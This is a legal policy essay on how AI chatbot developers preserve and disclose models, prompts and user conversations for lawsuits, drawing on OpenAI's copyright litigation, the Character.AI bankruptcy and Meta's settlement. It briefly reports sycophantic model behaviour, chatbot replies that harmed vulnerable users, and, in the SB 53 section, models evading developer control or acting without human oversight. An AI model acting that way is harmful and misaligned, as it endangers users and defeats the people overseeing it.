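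The copyright case shows why it matters whether logs predate a filter. OpenAI had added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million logs from before that change, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the change would be little help in estimating how often the unfiltered product copied an article. Similarly, conversations recorded after a developer improves its crisis responses provide little evidence about the version an injured person used.

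Saving old models is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The UCSF library reported in 2021 that storing, backing up and providing access to its files cost $0.96 per gigabyte a year. At that rate, storing the model would cost about $1,900 a year. Running it again would cost more, especially if it needed old hardware, but a company could wait until somebody had a reason to run it.

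Models, prompts and filters also contain far less personal information than conversations do, so a developer that deletes chats to protect users' privacy can't give the same reason for deleting the system prompt. It may, however, need to keep old models under tight security to prevent theft.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT logs

Conversations are harder to preserve, as the publishers' case against OpenAI shows. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and wrote to the company the next month about its duty to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep its output logs, which record users' conversations.

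Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI resisted what it called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request". It said that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws around the world gave them that right. Months later it still hadn't said whether it would keep the deleted chats without a court order.

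On 13 May 2025, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

She was concerned that the deleted chats might contain a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. The same could happen with AI companions, because users may be most likely to delete the conversations that trouble or embarrass them. Suppose a service has a million chats, and users delete 100,000 of them. If 1% of the deleted chats and 0.1% of the rest discuss self-harm, the total is 1,900. Someone who could see only the surviving chats would find 900 and put the rate at about half its true level.

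OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order, arguing that it forced the company to abandon "long-standing privacy norms". *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that Stein immediately refused, suggesting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. That reasoning answers the legal objection better than the privacy one, because few people who delete a conversation expect it to be kept for a newspaper's copyright claim, and most of those affected had nothing to do with the case.

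The two sides eventually agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved their deal on 9 October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to keep chats marked for deletion from 26 September onwards. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the outputs of certain agreed accounts.

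The saved data may matter to families suing over ChatGPT because it could include deleted conversations from May to September 2025. For much of that time, OpenAI was still using a version of GPT-4o that it knew to be sycophantic. But OpenAI saved these chats for copyright litigation, so the families' lawyers would be unwise to assume that it will keep them after that litigation ends.

### The fight over a sample of 20 million chats

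The publishers also asked to study a sample of 120 million conversations that OpenAI had kept from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's argument that producing the chats would invade users' privacy.

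The sample has gaps. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that it leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those from business accounts. The publishers allege more serious problems in the request for sanctions that they filed on 9 July 2026:

- OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and had to replace more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample as a result.
- It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.
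- It first produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 1,000 per chat.
- For two years it told the court that it couldn't readily search its logs, although it had already built tools to do so and had a separate set of 78 million chats with identifying details removed.

The publishers quote Wang as calling the first version of the sample "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January 2026. On the other points, the publishers' filing gives only their side, and *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) includes no immediate comment from the company. OpenAI had earlier described its redactions as "intentionally robust" and told the court that the 78 million chats came from the same data as the sample. It can also point out that Wang refused to order wholesale preservation in January 2025, which makes its earlier deletions easier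 to defend.

The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell jurors that the company deleted billions of logs. For the deletions after May 2025, the publishers may not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deprive them of evidence. A separate part of Rule 37 lets a judge punish a party for disobeying a discovery order, without the finding of intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its most severe sanctions. A family that fears losing evidence therefore has good reason to seek a specific preservation order early.

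The publishers also appeal to the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. This argument looks weaker for the lost data because, according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, the committee that wrote the 2015 rule meant to stop courts from relying on that power instead of the rule.

OpenAI has since used the sample in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company's expert found only 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats. Such copying is very rare if the sample is representative, but the true rate could be higher if the missing chats contained more of it, and nobody can check them now. A companion developer could likewise cite a low rate of dangerous replies after deleting many of the conversations most likely to contain them.

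### Four ways to keep conversations

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retention | Finding any person's conversations | Exposes everyone to leaks and later misuse |
| Sampling | Estimating how common a problem is | Will probably miss the person who is suing |
| De-identification | Letting outsiders read conversations | May remove important facts, or fail to hide who is speaking |
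| Custody by a third party | Protecting evidence from the company's own errors or collapse | Creates another store of private data to secure and pay for |

Sampling worked poorly in the copyright case partly because of the dispute over which chats were missing. For AI companions, sampling separate conversations can also miss users entirely. If a service keeps one conversation in every 1,000 at random, a user with 500 conversations has about a 61% chance of not appearing. Even if one of that user's conversations is kept, it won't show months of growing dependence.

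Sampling whole accounts would be better. A sample of one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would include 800,000 people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be about 1,200 people in the sample, and researchers could see what led up to those signs.

De-identification is difficult because the identifying details are often the evidence. A redaction tool that removes ages, relatives and places might make a 14-year-old's conversation about his mother look like one between two unknown adults. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "mother" or "school friend", would preserve more of the meaning, but a friend or relative might still recognise someone from an unusual story.

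A third party would avoid some of the problems that the publishers say they had when inspecting data on OpenAI's premises. They had to search its training data in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco with computers that OpenAI provided. They say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI's engineers later erased the programs and search results on one machine. Even if the erasure was an accident, it wouldn't have happened on a system that OpenAI didn't run.

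Who holds the records also matters when a company goes bankrupt, because a litigation hold is of little use if the company that issued it no longer has staff to carry it out.

A developer should keep all its versions and settings, a sample of accounts, and the full conversations of people reported to have come to serious harm. It can then let most users delete their chats.

### A model preservation rule

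The rule below is a proposal for a legislature, or for a settlement between a developer and a state.

| Part | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Archive each model, prompt and filter when it goes live. Freeze an account within 24 hours of a credible report that the user has died, been seriously injured or attempted suicide, or when the user or a bereaved family asks. Begin a company-wide hold once a lawsuit or investigation is likely. |
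| Records | For each version, everything needed to rerun it, and a log linking it to users' replies. For a frozen account, the chats, memory, flags, reviewers' notes and access logs. For a company-wide hold, internal records about the alleged harm. |
| Periods | Ten years after withdrawal for versions. Three years for a frozen account, or until a child turns 21 if that is later. Two years for sampled accounts. Longer if a case is pending. |
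| Access | An independent custodian holds frozen and sampled accounts. Outsiders need consent or a court order. The company can't use the data for training or marketing, and the custodian records every access. |
| Penalties | Daily fines for failing to archive versions or freeze accounts. In court, a presumption against a company that can't produce the version a plaintiff used. For lost conversations, the two levels of Rule 37(e). |

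The requirement to archive versions has to apply before anyone complains, because a company may replace a prompt long before it hears of an injury. The company could keep the models on its own secure systems and give the custodian a digital fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's file, and an altered file would produce a different code.

The ten-year period allows for claims by children. California generally gives an injured person two years to sue, but for a child the two years don't begin until they turn 18. Someone injured at ten could therefore have until their twentieth birthday to sue.

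The UCSF Industry Documents Library's recommendations already cover much of the detail needed for internal records. They call for files in their original format, which keeps tracked changes and email headers, and in two standard image and document formats. Each file should come with data such as its author, recipients, dates, last editor and software version. A log should give the reason for each redaction, and an independent agent, paid by the company, should settle disputes.

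Keeping this information from the start saves money. The library estimated that processing 10 million pages and maintaining them permanently would cost $3 million if they arrived complete and already redacted, but $5.3 million if its staff had to fill in missing details and remove private information.

The rule's most serious intrusion on privacy is freezing an account that its user wanted to delete, so living users should get notice and a chance to object. European law lets companies keep personal data they need for legal claims, an exception that is easier to justify for one injured person's account than for millions of strangers' chats. For the sampled accounts, the company should honour deletion requests but first add each deleted chat to a count by age group, model version and type of safety flag. Researchers could then tell, without reading the deleted chats, whether they differed from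 the rest.

Developers could object that a presumption against them is harsh when an engineer has made a mistake. The 2015 committee made severe sanctions harder to impose partly to stop companies from keeping too much data out of fear. That concern is much weaker for model versions, which cost little to store and reveal little about users, so a strict penalty for losing them is reasonable. The concern is serious for conversations, because a developer that faced ruin over every lost chat would have a strong reason never to let anyone delete one.

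## Obtaining the records and making them public

A company that has kept its records can refuse to share them unless someone with legal power demands them, and even then the public may never read them.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private discovery | Anyone whose lawsuit gets far enough | Documents, data and sworn testimony relevant to that case | What the parties file openly or show at trial |
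| State subpoena | An attorney general, often before suing | Records of a suspected violation | Usually nothing unless the state sues |
| FTC study | The FTC | Sworn answers and documents from companies it chooses | A report, usually about the industry as a whole |
| FTC investigation | The FTC | Documents and testimony about a suspected violation | A complaint or settlement, if there is one |
| Letter from a legislator | Any member of Congress | Whatever the company agrees to provide | The letter, and sometimes the reply |
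| Congressional subpoena | A committee | Documents and testimony | Whatever the committee publishes |
| Bankruptcy | Creditors, states and others with a stake | The company's assets, finances and conduct | Most court filings |

Discovery usually uncovers more than other methods, because lawyers can use one document to ask for the next. After Greg Brockman's diary surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand it over in the copyright litigation too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared a witness it had chosen to testify on its behalf. This type of deposition is useful for proving what a company knew, because the company has to find out the answers beforehand and the witness can't avoid a question just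 by saying he wasn't at the meeting.

An attorney general can often demand records before filing a lawsuit, as the coalition of 42 states did with OpenAI in June 2026. A family can't use that power, but it may benefit if the state later quotes the documents in a complaint.

The FTC doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law to order a study. Commissioner Mark Meador said the companion study was "not undertaken in service of a specific law enforcement purpose", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The findings will still guide the agency's enforcement, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that the agency had picked only a few firms "because we didn't want this thing to last forever".

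The FTC's report on AI companions was still forthcoming in June 2026, and there was no sign of it by early December, almost 15 months after the study began. An earlier FTC study, of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, took about a year and ended in a public staff report. Federal law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the companion report will probably summarise the companies' emails and other records instead of reproducing them.

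The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on 30 September. In October, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the first news reports didn't describe the conduct under investigation, so it is unclear how much of the investigation concerns companionship.

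Letters from senators, such as Josh Hawley's to Meta, have no legal force unless a committee backs them with a subpoena, but they can push an agency that has legal power. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) wrote about older people, whom the FTC's study doesn't separate from other adults aged 25 or over. Congress is also best placed to publish the records it gets, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over documents they put into a hearing record.

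### A request that survives a burden objection

Companies usually object first that a request would cost too much for what it is likely to produce. Federal courts weigh the cost, the importance of the evidence, the amount at stake and whether the plaintiff could get the information elsewhere. California's courts use a similar test.

A weak request might read:

> All documents and communications relating to the safety of your chatbot or to any harm to its users.

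A broad document request from a plaintiff can cover almost everything a safety team writes. If the company's search returns 3 million documents and reviewers read 50 an hour at $50 an hour, the review takes 60,000 hours and costs $3 million. A judge would probably refuse the request or tell the plaintiff to rewrite it.

A strong request for the same case might read:

> Produce the following for each model version that replied to the plaintiff's account between 1 March and 30 June 2025:
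>
> (a) the launch review, with its test results, thresholds and approvals;
>
> (b) all proposals made between 1 January and 30 June 2025 to reduce emotional dependence among users under 18, and all records of who accepted, postponed or rejected them, and why;
>
> (c) all messages about those proposals sent or received by the people who approved the launch, in email and in the Slack channels used for the launch;
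>
> (d) existing monthly counts of self-harm flags, by age group and model version.
>
> If you object to the burden of any item, state the number of documents and the estimated hours and cost, and produce the other items meanwhile.

If the request returns 25,000 documents, reviewing them costs $25,000. Each item concerns the product the plaintiff used and a question the jury will have to answer. Item (d) covers only counts that already exist, so the company can't complain about having to create a new study. The last sentence requires the company to quantify its objection, which a judge can then test.

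The FTC's "sufficient to show" wording often lets a company choose which documents to hand over, so item (b) uses "all" instead. For background facts, such as the company's organisation chart, "sufficient to show" takes less work and is good enough.

The two sides can settle many disputes over search terms by sampling. If "dependence" appears in 80,000 documents, reviewing them all at $1 each would cost $80,000, while reviewing a random 500 would cost $500. If five of those are relevant, the full set probably contains around 800 relevant documents, and a full review would cost about $100 for each one found. That may be worth paying in a wrongful-death case, or the lawyers might narrow the search to documents where "teen" or "minor" appears near "dependence".

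### Attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A company that claims the privilege has to prove that it applies. The privilege covers the communication, not the underlying facts, so an engineer can't make a bad test result secret by copying in a lawyer.

Companies normally list the documents they withhold in a privilege log, which describes each one without revealing the legal advice in it. If the other side challenges an entry, the judge may read the document privately before ruling. *Discovery Order*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a judge privately reviewing a redacted Meta document in a copyright case about AI. The plaintiffs argued that the redacted passages weren't privileged and that, if they were, the crime-fraud exception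 applied.

The crime-fraud exception removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. The most important recent ruling on the exception in this area concerns Meta's research on teenagers. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, describes four documents that Meta gave the District's lawyers and then demanded back. Researchers wrote them between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over young users' mental health.

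In two of the documents, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation researchers had planned to give executives. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta couldn't claim privilege over any of the four documents.

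Williams rejected the District's other arguments. A Meta executive had denied in an October 2021 interview that the company commissioned research and then brushed it "under the carpet". The District argued that Meta gave up its privilege on the subject by making this denial. She disagreed because the executive hadn't revealed legal advice or spoken to gain an advantage in court. An AI companion developer could therefore assure parents that it never hides research and still withhold its lawyers' messages about that research.

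Williams found only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof. She did not decide whether Meta followed the advice, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) noted. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Even if that is true, researchers could still have left findings out of the reports that executives read.

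Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, reports that Williams refused to change her ruling in January 2026. Other courts may not follow her. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reports that a federal judge in California declined that month to apply the exception to Meta documents about research on young users. These were probably the same four documents, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* lists the federal order under a title that mentions "Four Meta Documents". In July the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's ruling stand. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), it held only that the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable" error, which is much weaker than holding that the ruling was correct.

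The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that Williams expanded the exception. Its brief cites a lawyers' guide, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, presumably to show that advice about careful writing is routine. Some editing is legitimate, so the Chamber's concern is reasonable, but it is much harder to defend telling a researcher to delete a well-supported finding because an investigator might want it.

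Courts are divided on the exception, so a plaintiff in a chatbot case shouldn't depend on it. Seeking successive drafts and the underlying data is safer than seeking the lawyers' messages.

### Trade secrets and other people's chats

A developer will probably claim that its system prompts, classifier thresholds and models are trade secrets, but that rarely justifies withholding them altogether. California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to reveal it only if the refusal won't "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice", and judges usually let the other side's lawyers and experts see the material under restrictions. Much of the best evidence that a developer knew of harm, such as a message rejecting a session cap, contains nothing of much value to a competitor.

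Other users' conversations are a more serious problem because those users aren't in court to object. When Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called the disclosure "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court. The company said it was out of proportion to the needs of the case. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs, according to the National Law Review, so the sample was a tiny part of the total.

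Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but said they "cannot predominate where there is clear relevance and minimal burden", as quoted in Press Gazette. OpenAI had nearly finished removing identifying details, so little work remained, and only lawyers would be allowed to read the chats. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order partly because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

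A judge might weigh privacy more heavily in a case about AI companions, where a typical conversation could concern a user's marriage or a wish to die. The plaintiffs also need less of the text than the publishers, who had to look for copied sentences. A family trying to show that a problem was widespread mainly needs reliable counts. The family could ask for those first, then for a neutral expert to check a few hundred conversations and report how often the company's labels were wrong.

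### Protective orders and sealing

A protective order limits who may see the documents that the parties exchange. The two sides often draft it together. It speeds up discovery by letting the company mark documents "confidential" without a judge checking each one, so the mark shows only that the company wanted the document kept secret.

The wording affects other families too. Under a strict order, a lawyer who finds a damning memo can't show it to a regulator or a lawyer in a similar case, and may have to destroy it when their own case ends. Plaintiffs should ask for a clause that lets them keep the documents until related cases finish and share them with other litigants and government investigators who agree to the same restrictions.

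Sealing applies to documents filed with the court, which the public normally has a right to read. In California's federal courts, a party that wants to seal evidence about the central issues in a case generally has to give compelling reasons. OpenAI and Sam Altman did not meet that standard on 3 December 2026 in the lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. Survivors and the provincial government are among those suing OpenAI. OpenAI has said that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley called the defendants' request for "blanket"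 sealing of the chat logs "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

Corley also addressed OpenAI's specific reasons. The company cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI also hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Another company could still make that argument with better support.

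She agreed to withhold passages about making weapons. The plaintiffs had also asked to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are "a central issue". The rest of the logs were due for release on 8 December. They will show what the chatbot wrote, but evidence of who reviewed the first account and why nobody called the police would have to come from OpenAI's own records.

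Somebody outside a case can also ask a judge to unseal a file. A technology law clinic at New York University did so in April 2025 in a radio host's defamation suit against OpenAI in Georgia. Neither side opposed the request, and the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) found no showing that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. Journalists and researchers following the chatbot cases could do the same, particularly after a case ends, when nobody has much reason to pay lawyers to oppose the request.

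Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI was partly redacted from January to 7 October 2026. For those nine months, parents deciding whether to let a child use the app could not read the redacted passages. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy five days after the full text appeared, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

### The Character.AI settlements

The January 2026 settlements with Megan Garcia and the other families came before any trial, so no jury saw what Character.AI's staff wrote about teenagers or what Google learned before its deal with the company. The families' lawyers may have read some of this in discovery, but they may not be free to disclose it.

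The families had good reasons to settle. A trial would have exposed their children's most intimate conversations to cross-examination, and an appeal could have taken years. If they had still been suing in October, the bankruptcy would have paused their claims against Character.AI and left the families waiting with its other creditors.

The bankruptcy has made some information public. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to hide who was behind Smirks and Pangs, the newly formed company bidding for its platform, but the judge made Character.AI name the investor, Octave Advisors. The states told the court that the data for sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. If the second figure comes from Character.AI's own records, it is evidence of how many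 users the company knew were minors.

It is less clear what will happen to the staff's emails. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* puts the winning bid at over $32 million and lists the brand, apps, models and "certain other Company assets". Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Jones reports that a consumer privacy ombudsman joined the case on 18 November, but the ombudsman's job is to protect users' data, not evidence of what executives knew. States and families with claims could ask the judge to make the sale conditional on giving an independent custodian a copy of the company's internal records.

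### Public archives and Meta's confidential audit

The large document archives exist mainly because legal settlements required disclosure. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies opened their files to the public, and a second agreement that year, with 46 states, made them post documents online at their own expense. The consulting firm McKinsey had to publish records of its work for opioid makers under its 2021 settlement with the states. North Carolina's settlement with Juul the same year also required the company to release documents.

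Meta's settlement of 26 August 2026 mainly requires product changes. *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (Boyce, 2026) describes a combined limit for children of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook for five years, with compulsory pauses and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Bansal and Hendrix put the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, Meta will owe roughly $5 billion more and the daily limit will fall to one hour for ten years. A court had to approve the agreement.

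An independent auditor will inspect Meta's internal records. The auditor must be acceptable to both Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general, and can report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The public will apparently not see any of the audit reports.

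The auditor may not measure harm at all. Boyce announced checks on the "effectiveness" of the new features. But on a panel transcribed in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute said that much of the agreement's text relies on Meta's own definitions of harm. She wanted the auditor to ask young people whether they sleep and concentrate better. She thought the agreement allowed this but didn't require it, so whether it happens depends largely on the work plan that the auditor and the committee draw up.

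Publishing the audits would help parents, but it wouldn't replace an archive, because the auditor checks whether Meta is carrying out the agreement now, while a tobacco-style release would have covered what Meta's staff wrote before anyone sued. Some of that material may still come out through the lawsuits by individuals and school districts, which the settlement leaves in place.

### The case for confidentiality

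A company that fears hundreds of copycat lawsuits may agree to pay more or change its product sooner if its documents stay private. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called the relief from Meta "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". If the states had insisted on an archive, Meta might have let the jury decide, and children would have waited longer for the new limits.

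An auditor may also learn more in private. Engineers will probably be franker about a weak safeguard if they don't expect their words to be published. A public description of the weakness could also help someone get around the safeguard. Junior employees named in a public archive may be harassed over a clumsy joke.

Redacting documents or delaying their release can address most of these concerns. A description of an unfixed weakness can wait until engineers have fixed it, but that doesn't justify hiding who rejected a session cap three years ago. The argument about bargaining is stronger, and it should usually be decisive for a bereaved family, who shouldn't have to give up money or privacy to inform everyone else. A state sues on behalf of the public, so it has much less excuse for leaving the public without the evidence.

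Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard" and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The state's case against OpenAI could test whether a chatbot counts as a public hazard.

### A draft disclosure clause

The terms below are written for a settlement between a state and an AI companion developer.

1. **Scope.** The company releases every document, data summary and deposition transcript that it gave the state, including those that nobody filed in court.
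2. **Host.** An independent library receives the files in their original format and makes them searchable. The company pays the full cost in advance.
3. **Timing.** Documents that either side has quoted in court become public within 90 days. The rest follow every three months, and the last within two years.
4. **Users.** Conversations stay private unless the user, or the family of a user who has died, consents. Counts and test results are released.
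5. **Staff.** Officers, directors and anyone who approved a launch or rejected a safety measure are named. Everyone else gets a consistent label, such as "Researcher 4".
6. **Trade secrets and security.** A neutral reviewer decides on each redaction. A redaction lapses after three years unless the company shows that disclosure would still do specific harm.
7. **Privilege.** The company may withhold privileged documents but publishes its privilege log. A judge decides any dispute.
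8. **Audits.** The auditor publishes a yearly summary that covers harm to users as well as compliance.
9. **Successors.** The clause binds any buyer or bankruptcy trustee. The library receives a complete copy before a sale closes.
10. **Enforcement.** The court keeps control of the case until the last release, and the company pays a fixed sum for each day it is late.

The consistent labels in the fifth term let a reader follow one researcher's warnings from the first test to the launch without learning her name. The ninth term matters most for small companies, which may go out of business before they finish releasing the records.

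Cost is a poor reason to refuse an archive. At the UCSF library's estimate of $3 million for 10 million well-prepared pages, it would cost one four-thousandth of Meta's guaranteed payment. A company would probably object most to the first term, because it would give every future plaintiff a head start. If the state has to compromise, it could accept a slower timetable in return for keeping the full scope.

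A family settling on its own has less bargaining power, so its lawyers might seek only the right to keep the documents they already have and to give them to any regulator that asks.

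## Protecting employees who disclose evidence

A court can order a company to hand over records, but a lawyer has to know enough to ask for them. Employees often have that knowledge, and they can warn a regulator while a product is still in use, long before a lawsuit reaches discovery.

### What an insider adds

An insider may know that a record exists, what staff call it and who made the decision it describes. Senator Hawley could demand every draft of Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" because a leak had revealed the title. OpenAI employees told reporters about a Slack channel on sycophancy, so a plaintiff's lawyer can now request that channel instead of searching millions of messages. An outsider might not think to search for "stickiness" unless an insider explained that a team used the word to mean dependence.

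Insiders' accounts can also support a lawsuit before the plaintiff has any documents. In their summary of the case that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix mention whistleblowers who say the company rushed out successive models without enough safety testing.

An employee sees only part of a company and may misremember or hold a grudge, so her account is most useful as a guide to the company's records. If she gives a regulator a memo's title, date, author and location, the regulator can use its own powers to demand the memo. The company then can't easily dispute that the memo is genuine, and the employee doesn't have to take a copy.

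### A researcher with a memo

In the invented example of the pre-launch memo, a safety researcher found that a new model discouraged test "teenagers" from confiding in a parent. A vice-president replied, "Let's watch it after launch." Suppose the researcher is an employee in California and now wants to tell somebody else. The table roughly summarizes her position in December 2026.

| What she does | Main protection | Main gap |
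|---|---|---|
| Tells a manager | California's general whistleblower law | She must reasonably believe the company is breaking a law |
| Tells the state attorney general or the FTC | The same law, plus immunity from trade secret claims | The same |
| Tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal securities law | The report must concern a possible securities violation |
| Tells Congress | California's law, most clearly if a committee is holding an inquiry | Less certain for an unprompted letter to one senator |
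| Tells a journalist | Very little | The company may dismiss her and sue for breach of confidentiality |
| Copies the memo | No general right | The outcome depends on how she got it, how much she took and who received it |

An employee has good reason to tell a manager first, in writing. If the law covers her concern, the email is her proof that she raised it before any retaliation. It also records when she told someone with authority, which may help an injured user years later.

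### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. She can report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that the section doesn't cover danger to the public unless a violation of the law is involved. New York's law covers such danger even without a violation, and LawAI reads it as including significant harm to even one person.

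The California law has no minimum number of victims either, so a violation affecting one child is enough. The researcher's difficulty is that no statute plainly forbids a chatbot from discouraging a teenager from talking to his mother. She would be in a much stronger position if the company had advertised that the model "encourages teens to talk to their parents", because she could then report a deceptive claim. A colleague who found the company ignoring the suicide procedures required by SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, would also have a clear violation to report.

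An employee can be protected even if she is wrong about the law, as long as her belief is reasonable. But a psychologist or engineer may stay silent because they don't know which statute applies.

The section also leaves out contractors. At an AI companion developer, they may read flagged conversations or test how the chatbot treats a distressed user. LawAI thinks some contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue they are really employees.

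The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat because she can claim damages.

### Does SB 53 cover companion harms?

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, protects some employees who warn of a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The researcher needs that protection, but the law's definitions exclude almost everything she might report.

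Under State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
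- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an AI companion with 20 million users contributes to 200 serious injuries a year. That is about four times the threshold, but each injury follows from a different user's conversations, so no single incident comes close to meeting it. LawAI makes the same point about a model that might kill hundreds of people at different times and in different ways.

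A lawyer who argued that releasing the faulty model was the single incident would still have to show that the model had acted in one of the three listed ways. Encouraging a suicide is a separate crime from murder in California, and SB 53 doesn't list it. Dependence, delusions and sexual conversations with minors are even further from the definition.

SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law's rules, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risks. Those rules provide the best argument that the protection extends to reports about companions. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including a loss of control of a model that causes "death or bodily injury", and a single death is enough. If a chatbot ignored its safety instructions and encouraged a user to kill himself, an employee might argue that the developer had lost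 control of it and should have reported the death.

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control," so the argument is possible, but it is a stretch because the developer could still change the chatbot or switch it off. A court would probably read the phrase alongside the other risks the law covers, such as stolen models and systems that deceive their developers.

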